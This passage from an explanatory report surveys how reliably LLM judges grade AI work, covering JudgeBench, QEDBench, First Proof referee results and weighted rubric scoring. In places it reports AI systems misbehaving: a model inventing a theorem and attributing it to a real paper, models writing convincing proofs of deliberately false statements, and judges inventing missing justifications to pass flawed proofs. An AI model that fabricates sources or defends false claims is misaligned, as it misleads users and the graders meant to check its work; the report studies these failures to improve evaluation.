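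Feuer and colleagues found signs of a strong halo effect when they audited Arena-Hard Auto, a version of Arena-Hard with 500 questions. The judges were supposed to mark the five criteria separately, including conciseness and completeness, which often conflict. But for most pairs of criteria, the correlation between the marks was above 0.93. Some correlation is natural because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but values this high mean that the five marks contain little more information than a single one.

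The audit also tested whether the five marks explained the overall verdict. They accounted for about 74% of the variation for GPT-4o-mini, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off, so most of that model's verdict depended on something other than the stated criteria. With reasoning switched on, the figure rose to 29%. Marking each criterion on its own changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the models the same. All four judges in the audit are now old, but the number of criteria can affect current judges too. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, December 2026) found that judges were more lenient about a rule when it was part of a longer list.

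### JudgeBench: telling right from wrong on hard problems

These biases matter less if the judge can find the error. A judge that works out the channel's capacity correctly doesn't need to compare the answers' length or formatting. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to measure how well models judge answers to problems they have trouble solving.

The researchers started with difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding whose answers could be checked. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and for the rest they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge could not use differences in style between models or favour answers from its own model family. Automatic checks sometimes reject a correct answer because of its format, so a second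 model also graded every answer, and the researchers dropped those on which the two methods disagreed, which left 350 pairs.

Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted. A judge that picked at random each time would score about 25%, and one that picked at random but chose the same answer in both orders would score 50%. A judge that always picked whichever answer came first would score zero.

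GPT-4o scored 51% with a prompt that asked only for a verdict and 57% with the Arena-Hard prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64%. The researchers then asked the models to solve the same problems themselves:

| Model | All problems: solved | All problems: judged correctly | Maths: solved | Maths: judged correctly | Coding: solved | Coding: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
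| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems. They should have judged better, because a judge can try to solve the problem, choose the answer that matches its own, and guess if neither does. That would at least match its solving score, and lucky guesses would raise it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, so seeing the right answer next to a wrong one did not help it.

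The average combines very different results across subjects. All three models judged mathematics better than they solved it, and Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in a mathematical solution are fairly easy to spot. The models did much worse as judges in coding. They had to read two programs and work out which would fail on some input, without being able to run either.

### The newest scores

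Judges have improved a great deal since then. *Reliability without Validity* ran JudgeBench in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 92.0% and GPT-5.4 on 81.2%. The newer study counted a single verdict for each pair, while the original required the same verdict with the answers in both orders, so the scores are not directly comparable. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the newer study, ten points higher than before, which gives a rough idea of how much the method matters. The study switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they might do better in normal use.

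These results don't show that the models can grade problems they cannot solve, because JudgeBench contains problems that were difficult for GPT-4o in 2024, and a much stronger model can solve most of them. Tan and colleagues showed that the source of the answers matters by making a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. An equally hard test for Gemini 3.1 Pro would need pairs from problems that it sometimes gets wrong.

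### What a judge relies on when it cannot check

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, tested LLM judges on three sets of mathematics problems. The judge saw two answers and had to decide whether both were right, both were wrong, or only one was right, and which one. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was correct 90% of the time on school word problems, 74% on multiple-choice algebra and 61% on competition problems. The four strongest judges recognised more than 95% of the cases where both answers were right. They had the most trouble when both were wrong, the case that matters most for false passes.

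The researchers then looked at pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer came from the model that was better at mathematics overall, the judges usually chose it, and in some cases Llama 3.1 70B did so nearly every time. If it came from the weaker model, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. The researchers suggest that stronger models explain their answers more convincingly, even when the answers are wrong.

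They also predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from surface features, such as the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Someone could therefore forecast most of the verdicts without following the mathematics. This does not prove that the judges paid attention to style, because stronger models write differently and are also right more often.

A preference for answers that look like a strong model's work is right on average, so the judges reliably identified which of two models was better overall. They were much less useful for picking the right answer to a particular problem. The researchers got better results by having the judge solve the problem too, then taking the majority among its answer and the two candidates. Errors on individual problems are tolerable in a leaderboard if they roughly cancel out, but not when a bank has to accept or reject a single valuation.

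All the judges in that study are old open models, but later work reached a similar conclusion. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) compared solving and verifying on multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Models were often less accurate at verifying an answer than at solving the same task. They were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise correct. The valuation in the first section has an error of this kind, because one formula refers to the wrong column. Explicit evaluation criteria made the models more accurate.

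Skill in conversation is also a poor guide to whether a model can reject bad work. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, found that a high rating for a model's overall quality did not predict that it would recognise a high share of invalid outputs.

A reference answer can make up for some of what the judge doesn't know, if the reference is good. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues had people label 1,200 AI answers as correct or incorrect. Feuer and colleagues report that Krumdick's team found that the quality of the reference affects how well a judge performs.

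Even a correct reference may not be enough outside mathematics. GPT-4o had a correct reference analysis when it graded the Polish legal examination described earlier, but it still missed many of the legal weaknesses. A judge can compare a numerical answer with the reference in one step, whereas to grade a legal answer it has to follow the whole argument and decide whether each departure from the reference is a mistake or an acceptable alternative.

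### Mistakes that the agent and the judge share

A judge is most useful as a second opinion if it makes different mistakes from the agent. But language models learn from much of the same public text, and developers sometimes train one model on the output of another, so the judge may share the agent's mistakes. Suppose most textbook exercises about channels limit the power of the signal. An agent and a judge that both learned from them might put the 2 straight into the formula. Both would then get 0.79 bits, and the judge would pass the wrong answer with high confidence.

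The evidence is clearest when the agent and the judge are the same model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with false reference answers, judges readily accepted a false reference if it matched the wrong answer they would have given themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower score on JudgeBench pairs made from its own answers is consistent with this, although those pairs were somewhat harder for the other judges too.

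The evidence that different models share mistakes is weaker. The family bias in *Play Favorites* could come from shared mistakes or from a shared taste in writing. Stephan and colleagues found that two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 70B were accurate on nearly the same combinations of candidate models, and they mention similar training data as a possible reason. But judges can have similar accuracy and still fail on different answers.

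Models do not share all their errors, so combining their scores can help. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that averaging the scores of several models from different companies consistently worked better than running one model several times. The average of two cheap models was often better than a single run of an expensive one. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) proposes giving less weight to judges on a panel whose outputs are highly correlated, since near-copies of one opinion add little.

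### Better judges through reasoning and training

Letting a judge reason for longer can improve its accuracy. In the original JudgeBench results, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that works through a problem before it replies, scored 71% at its lowest reasoning setting, 77% at the middle one and 81% at the highest. GPT-4o scored 57% with the same prompt.

The gain from reasoning appears to be smaller for the best recent models. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that switching on built-in reasoning substantially improved small and medium-sized judges, including GPT-5.4 Mini, but made almost no difference to frontier ones. Its judges already had to write a long, structured justification before giving a score, which may have served the same purpose. Reasoning also makes a model better at solving problems, so a judge that grades more accurately with more reasoning may do so only because it can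 now solve the problem. That still leaves the problems that are too hard for it to solve even with reasoning.

Developers also train models specifically to score answers. These are called reward models, and they are usually trained on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on JudgeBench, compared with 41% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. A larger Skywork model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one.

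This approach worked less well on research mathematics. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) used two reward models specialised in mathematics to choose the best of nine AI-written solutions to each problem, four of which were correct. One model chose a correct solution 37% of the time and the other 8%. A random choice would have been correct 44% of the time.

### Consequence-Based Utility: testing a solution on related problems

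Son and colleagues propose grading a solution by how much it helps solve similar problems with known answers, instead of asking a model whether the solution is correct. They reason that a correct solution to a difficult problem usually contains a method that also works on similar problems. They call their measure Consequence-Based Utility.

The grader puts the original problem and one candidate solution into a model's prompt as a worked example. The model then tries to solve a related problem, and software checks its answer against the known one. The grader repeats this many times on each related problem, and the candidate's score is the share of attempts that are correct. Suppose the model gets 40 of 64 attempts right after reading candidate A and 22 of 64 after reading candidate B. The scores are 0.63 and 0.34, so the grader ranks A higher.

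One problem in the study is about a Coxeter group, an algebraic structure built from reflections, of type D₈. A correct solution shows that the requested quantity equals the number of left cells, which is 11,504. A plausible wrong solution makes most of the same argument but assumes that there are as many left cells as irreducible representations, a different kind of object, and answers 170. A related problem with a known answer is about the same quantity for a group of type E₇. A model that follows the wrong solution's method there will also count irreducible representations, and its answer will not match the known one. This mismatch gives the grader a reason to doubt the solution, even if the model knows too little about left cells to notice the error directly.

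The researchers tested the method on 70 problems written by university mathematicians, 38 of which none of the leading models they tried had solved. Each had nine AI-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, and people had checked the reasoning as well as the final answer. The same open models served either as ordinary judges, scoring solutions from 1 to 10, or as solvers in the new method. The judges graded each solution 64 times, so that both methods cost about the same. These are the shares of problems for which the top-ranked solution was correct:

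| Model | As an LLM judge | With Consequence-Based Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% |

The gain ranged from 2 to 14 percentage points. With Qwen3-235B, however, the new method ranked fewer of the correct solutions in the top five than ordinary judging did. The new method still separated right from wrong solutions better than the judges did on problems that the model usually failed to solve. It was also less sensitive to style and to appeals to authority, and it gave lower scores to solutions that skipped steps without justification. The graders didn't include any of the strongest models of the time, so the advantage over a frontier judge could be smaller.

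The method still needs experts. The mathematicians wrote the related problems and their solutions, and each original problem with its accompanying material cost about $600. A new area of research may have no related problems with known answers. A solution with the right method and a slip that affects only the original problem could also get a high score, because it would still help with the related ones.

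The test has a good chance of exposing an error in the method. If an agent reused the formulas from the faulty valuation workbook to value a second company whose correct valuation was already known, the result would usually be wrong too, and comparing it with the known valuation would show that.

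## Mathematical proofs that look right

Each step in a mathematical proof has to follow from earlier steps or known results, so one false step can invalidate pages of correct work. Someone might still use the valuation with the misplaced formula as a rough guide, because its price was believable, but a proof with a hole at its decisive step does not establish its theorem. The false step also looks much like the true ones around it, with the same notation and wording. Proofs are therefore a clear test of whether a judge checks the work or only forms an impression of it. Mathematicians can also usually agree on whether an argument is valid, which gives researchers a firmer ground truth than they have for work such as a client pitch.

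### Right answers from unsound arguments

A correct final answer does not show that the argument is valid. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number C such that (a + b)(1/a + 1/b) is at least C for all positive a and b. An agent tries a = b = 1 and gets 4, tries a few other pairs and gets larger numbers, and answers 4. The answer is right, but these examples do not rule out a pair that gives less. To prove the answer, the agent would need to show that the product equals 2 + a/b + b/a, and that a/b + b/a is at least 2 because (a − b)² is never negative.

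IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities, measures how often models reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. It turns each inequality into a question with a checkable answer, such as the best constant, and uses LLM judges to check the steps as well. Four judges each look for one kind of flaw: generalising from special cases, skipping logical steps, treating rounded values as exact, or miscalculating. They did better than a general-purpose judge. The benchmark covered 29 models, all now old. Accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points when the steps counted as well as the answer, and o1, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models, got less than 10% of the problems fully right.

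Some evaluations of research mathematics still compare only the conclusions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a system tested on ten research-level problems. A second language model graded the results against the published answers, and the paper notes that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

### QEDBench: 272 problems, five solvers and seven judges

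*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) measured how well LLM judges grade whole proofs. It used 272 problems in ten subjects from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, each reworded so that a model could not easily recall a published solution. Five models tried to prove every statement: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the more than 1,300 resulting proofs. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven judge models graded the same proofs: GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick.

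The marks were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. A mark of 0.9 meant the author failed to explain something true, such as a small edge case. A mark of 0.75 meant the proof contained an error, even a small one that didn't affect the rest of the proof.

A single clause can decide whether a proof passes. One problem concerns a network of n points in which any set of exactly n/2 points has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, for some fixed α above zero. The proof must build a path that visits a given series of large sets in order. A good proof tracks every point the path could have reached so far and shows that there are always at least n/2 of them. Before using the neighbour condition to take the next step, it has to pick exactly n/2 of those points, because the condition is stated only for sets of that size. If the author applies the condition to a larger set,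 with no sign of having noticed the difference, the proof gets 0.75 and fails.

In analysis, many proofs narrowly failed because of similar slips. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of confusing pointwise convergence, where a sequence of functions converges at every point, with uniform convergence, where it does so at a common rate everywhere. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous from 0 to 1 and converge at every point there, but their limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it jumps to 1. Someone who confuses the two kinds of convergence could "prove" that this limit is continuous.

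The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The last column below is a calculation from the other two and the experts' pass rate:

| Judge | Proofs passed | False pass rate | Share of passed proofs that were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | about 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 27% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge overall, but it passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes offset each other. Out of 100 proofs, it passed about 13 of the 32 flawed ones and rejected about eight of the 68 correct ones, giving it the highest false fail rate of the seven judges (12.3%). Gonzalez and colleagues compare their results with those of Jain and colleagues (2025), whose judges correctly identified more than 96% of correct outputs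 but less than 25% of invalid ones.

All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier. The method may also have put some of them at a disadvantage. Each judge first had to return only a score, and a second prompt then asked it to justify that score, so a model without built-in reasoning, such as Llama 4 Maverick, graded each proof without writing out any analysis. Reasoning first might have lowered its false pass rate, because reasoning helped smaller judges in other tests.

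### Generous in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The judges overrated proofs most in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, where the proofs were also worst. Experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. Llama 4 Maverick's marks in this field averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 higher. Combinatorics proofs often need a new construction, such as an exact matching between two collections. In ordinary differential equations, where many proofs follow a standard recipe, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem. A developer who tested a judge mainly on routine material would greatly overestimate how well it grades.

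In complex analysis, several judges instead gave lower marks than the experts did, with Grok 4 lower by 0.15 and DeepSeek-V3 by 0.14. This field often uses contour integrals, which are integrals along a path in the complex plane. Specialists accept some standard steps in these calculations without a written derivation, but the judges took marks off when the derivation was missing.

A reference proof can make a judge too harsh as well. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used an AI judge to compare AI-written proofs with human ones. The judge reported that three of the AI proofs had left out a case about cubes. The human proof, by Heath, covered that case, but the theorem did not require it. Experts decided that the AI had proved exactly what the theorem stated, and overturned all three verdicts.

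Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether more specific instructions would improve a judge. Each problem had an expert rubric, which accepted any sound argument and allowed steps that a specialist would find trivial, and a course-specific rubric, which penalised proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' was 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one, and the average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. The researchers conclude that a model's own standard of rigour largely overrides such instructions.

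That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports, because the human experts used only the expert rubric. A judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly would have marked down some proofs that the experts had good reason to pass, so there was little reason to expect closer agreement with the experts. But the judges' marks barely changed under the course-specific rubric, even though it banned tools that the models used often. Their average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell only from 0.957 to 0.926.

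### A circular proof that all seven judges missed

One of the flawed proofs in QEDBench is short enough to follow in full. It concerns Q(√5), the system of all numbers a + b√5 where a and b are rational (whole numbers or fractions). An automorphism of this system is a rule φ that sends each number in the system to a number in the system, reaches every number exactly once, and satisfies φ(x + y) = φ(x) + φ(y) and φ(xy) = φ(x)φ(y). Part of the task is to prove that every automorphism sends each rational number to itself.

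The correct argument builds up from the number 1:

1. Since 0 + 0 = 0, φ(0) = φ(0) + φ(0), so φ(0) = 0.
2. Since 1 × 1 = 1, φ(1) equals its own square, so it is 0 or 1. It cannot be 0, because φ already sends 0 there. So φ(1) = 1.
3. Any positive whole number n is a sum of n ones, so φ(n) = n. Since n + (−n) = 0, φ(−n) = −n too.
4. For a fraction m/n, multiplying by n gives m. So n × φ(m/n) = φ(m) = m, and φ(m/n) = m/n.

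Since φ fixes every rational, the square of φ(√5) is φ(5) = 5, so φ(√5) is either √5 or −√5. There are therefore exactly two automorphisms, one that changes nothing and one that turns a + b√5 into a − b√5.

The AI-written proof assumed that φ fixes the rationals while trying to prove it. Someone might make this mistake in a single line by writing that for any rational q, φ(q) = φ(q × 1) = q × φ(1) = q. The middle step looks like routine algebra, but the rule for multiplication gives φ(q) × φ(1). Replacing φ(q) with q assumes that φ fixes q, which is what the line is supposed to prove.

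All seven judges missed the circularity. The error is hard to catch by whether the proof looks right, because every statement in such a proof is true. Automorphisms do fix the rationals, and a more advanced proof could cite that fact without proving it. A judge that checks only whether each line is true will find nothing wrong. It also has to check whether the proof is allowed to assume the line at that point.

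### Why judges let false steps through

In QEDBench, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, so LaTeX density accounted for about 3% of the variation in their marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no such pattern. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that judges showed almost no favouritism towards models from their own family. Asking the judges for a plain pass or fail did not make them stricter.

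RealMath-Eval gives another reason to doubt that style is the whole explanation. It tested judges on human students' solutions, which lack the polish of AI writing, and the judges graded them inaccurately. They were still inaccurate after the researchers rewrote the solutions in a uniform style, which should have removed most of the problem if the judges had only been reacting to style.

Judges sometimes accept an argument without testing it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which judges accepted flawed solutions to olympiad problems. In one, the solution combined two inequalities in an algebraically invalid way, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated the invalid step in its own analysis and approved it. In another, the solution left out part of a case analysis, and the judge made up the missing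 justification and passed the proof. Naik and colleagues found both kinds of error in all the models they studied.

Models that write proofs have a similar weakness. For BrokenMath (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered recent competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time and often produced a convincing argument for it. A judge could in principle reject each of these proofs by finding a counterexample to the statement, but a judge that assumes the statement is true has no reason to look for one.

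### Graders designed for proofs

These results mostly come from general models with fairly simple prompts, and researchers have built better graders. Ma and colleagues created ProofBench (2025), a set of AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems with expert marks from 0 to 7, and used it to tune a grader. The grader receives a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs several times and combines the results. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. When it picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, the chosen solutions averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 when a simple right-or-wrong judge chose and 4.62 when the choice followed the experts' own marks. But new theorems don't come with the reference solution and marking scheme that this grader uses.

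Naik and colleagues tested whether good grading needs the most expensive models. They had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models grade olympiad-level solutions from three collections, including ProofBench. With ordinary prompts, mean balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of that gap came from false passes. The small models' false pass rates were 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while their false fail rates differed by only 1.1 points. The wording of the prompt could matter more than the size of the model. When the prompt demanded strict step-by-step checking, GPT-5.2 rejected so many correct proofs that its balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

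The researchers then had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the right error in each of 140 flawed proofs. The search produced 12 prompts, and for all but three of the proofs, at least one of them worked. No single prompt came close to that. With the strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", the model found 108 of the errors. The "Proof Repair" prompt uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

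Prompts for finding errors also lead the model to report errors in correct proofs, and with some of these prompts it rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A second search was therefore run for a combination of prompts that would balance wrong rejections against wrong acceptances. The final version calls the model 12 times. Five calls use the same general prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt, such as one for checking that the conditions of every cited theorem hold. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

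On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models. Its verdicts also became more stable, with three repeated runs all agreeing on 92.0% of the proofs, up from 76.8%. The comparison with the frontier models is somewhat unequal, since the small model got 12 calls per verdict and they got one. But for a developer grading millions of proofs, 12 calls to a small model may well be cheaper than one call to a large one.

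Another approach is to rewrite the proof before judging it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each proof as short blocks in ordinary language. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The judge checks the blocks one at a time, assuming that the earlier results each one uses are correct, and a final step identifies which objections are serious. The rewritten proof has the modular structure of a formal proof but not its guarantee of correctness, because a language model still does the checking.

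One of their examples is a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first shows that a certain set cannot contain both a number d and its negative. It later treats this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The two statements are some distance apart in the full solution, and a reader who only half remembers the first could easily accept the second, whereas the block puts them next to each other.

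The method helps, but long papers are still difficult. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error. Given eight attempts at each paper, GPT-5.4 Mini found more of the known errors with the blocks than without them, but it still missed roughly 40%. In 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, it found about 90% of the errors with either method.

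### Research proofs and thirty referees

The hardest proofs to grade are those of results that no one has published. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects problems from researchers who have solved them but not published the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how 30 experts graded AI solutions to ten of these problems in June 2026. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They used four journal-style grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject.

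A solution passed if it was flawless or needed only minor, rather than major, revisions. If it contained an error or a gap, the organisers told referees to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing it. The revisions were minor if the referee would be confident enough not to need to see the correction.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (mainly GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
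| UCLA Moonshot Harness (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because a technical fault prevented it from answering one problem. Errors also disrupted several of Momus's runs. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. On a problem about a random process, ProofCouncil found a correct argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. On a metric geometry problem, no system came close to a proof.

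The referees often complained that solutions gave great detail on the routine parts and too little on the hardest step. Some solutions said only that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that do not contain the claimed result. The clearest case is ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the geometry problem, which the mathematician Larry Guth set. The model attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper exists, but the model had made up the theorem, which was essentially equivalent to the result it had to prove. A judge that did not open the paper would have seen a correct deduction from a properly cited source.

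Another error took more expertise to find, and the editors noted that a non-expert would struggle to isolate it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its solution to the problem about the random process as a complete proof that the process can have at most one long-run equilibrium. At the key step, it misstated a theorem, citing it as proof that a property holds everywhere. The theorem proves only that the property holds almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Dealing with those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem.

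Bad writing could also obscure a correct proof. The UCLA system answered a topology question correctly in a solution that one referee called "the one most poorly written". The solution was far too long and relied throughout on the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees worked out what the word meant and passed the mathematics with minor revisions. A grader that scored presentation would probably have rated this solution below the invented theorem.

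Even specialists found some solutions hard to grade. ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence in geometry, depended on a "fact" that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. The editors rejected it. On a problem about operator algebras, one referee put ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution between the same two grades. Its strategy works, but it cites a paper for the main technical result and gives no hint of how to apply it. Neither case affects the number of passes, but other solutions were close to the pass line. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten because some answers fell on the edge of "minor revisions".

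People can also accept a proof too early. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially thought one of its attempts in an earlier First Proof exercise was probably correct, then reassessed it after experts criticized it.

### A newer judge on the same proofs

The June referee reports describe each error in detail, so Barkallah and colleagues could use them to test a newer judge. They left out one system's solutions and kept only the proofs that every referee had called flawless or every referee had sent back for major revisions. This left 16 proofs, 13 of which contained a total of 24 separate errors. The judge was GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, with web access so that it could look up definitions and cited results. To get credit for finding an error, it had to identify where the error was and explain what was wrong.

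| Method | Share of the 24 errors found | Share of objections that matched a referee's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reading the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 checking block by block | 66% | 77% |

Repeating the check hardly helped the plain judge, which kept missing the same errors, but it raised the block method's figure to 71%. These figures are not directly comparable with QEDBench's false pass rates, because a judge that finds one of two errors in a proof will still reject it. The sample is also very small and excludes solutions on which referees disagreed. Still, GPT-5.5, which is newer than any judge in QEDBench and had more time and better tools, missed nearly half of the specific errors that specialists had found.

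Solvers have improved since then. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, held in October, 30 reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Every solution from the one system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, contained major errors. This round used a different scoring system, which marked correctness from −1 to 1 and set the pass mark at 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate. Negative marks gave systems a reason to submit nothing rather than a wrong proof that would waste a referee's time. Siege, a system from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, withheld half of its answers.

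In October, the reviewers also marked exposition separately from correctness. ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions out of ten, but a third of its answers received a negative average mark for exposition.

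## How a rubric turns criteria into a score

First Proof's October reviewers split each grade in two. A rubric splits it much further, into a separate mark for each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) calls this an analytic rubric, whereas a holistic rubric gives only a single overall grade.

### Who writes the criteria

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Every criterion should test one thing and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. The task's writer gives each criterion one of six levels of importance, then a weight within that level's range. Essential points are worth 8 to 10 and optional details 1 to 3. Faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code, have negative weights down to −10. A second expert reviews and edits the result.

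One PRBench question is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without being forced to sell any. An answer earns 10 points for stating the formula for the liquidity ratio, 10 for giving at least three numerical early-warning triggers, and 7 for naming at least two ways to time payments. The formula is either right or wrong, but a judge that reads the second criterion literally could accept three triggers set at useless levels.

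PRBench takes much of its method from OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the patient for urgent care when necessary, and adds or subtracts points.

Larger tasks need longer lists of criteria. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They split each paper's main results into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 criteria in total.

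### The weighted sum

PRBench and HealthBench calculate the score for one answer like this:

S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) / P

Here S is the score, k is the number of criteria, and w₁ is the weight of the first criterion. Its mark, m₁, is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The other criteria work the same way. P is the sum of the positive weights, which is the most points an answer can earn. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so a mark of 1, which means that the answer has the fault, lowers the score.

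Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 10, 7 and 3, and a fault worth −4. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but has the fault scores (10 + 3 − 4) / 20 = 45%. An answer with enough faults can score below zero. PRBench averages the scores over all tasks and reports zero if the average is negative.

PaperBench arranges its criteria in a tree. The judge grades only the smallest requirements, and each larger one gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If one result accounts for half of a paper's score, one experiment for a quarter of that result's score, and one requirement for a fifth of that experiment's score, then the requirement is worth ½ × ¼ × ⅕ = 2.5% of the final score.

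A rubric score can be wrong for three reasons. The judge may misjudge a criterion, the rubric may leave out the criterion that decides whether the work is right, or points from easy criteria may offset a failure on the decisive one when the scores are added up. A more accurate judge would fix only the first problem.

### Misjudged criteria

All three benchmarks compared a judge's marks with those of experts, and they report F1. A judge gets a high F1 for a class, such as met criteria, only if it finds most of the items in that class and is usually right when it assigns an item to it. HealthBench and PRBench average the F1 for met criteria and the F1 for unmet criteria.

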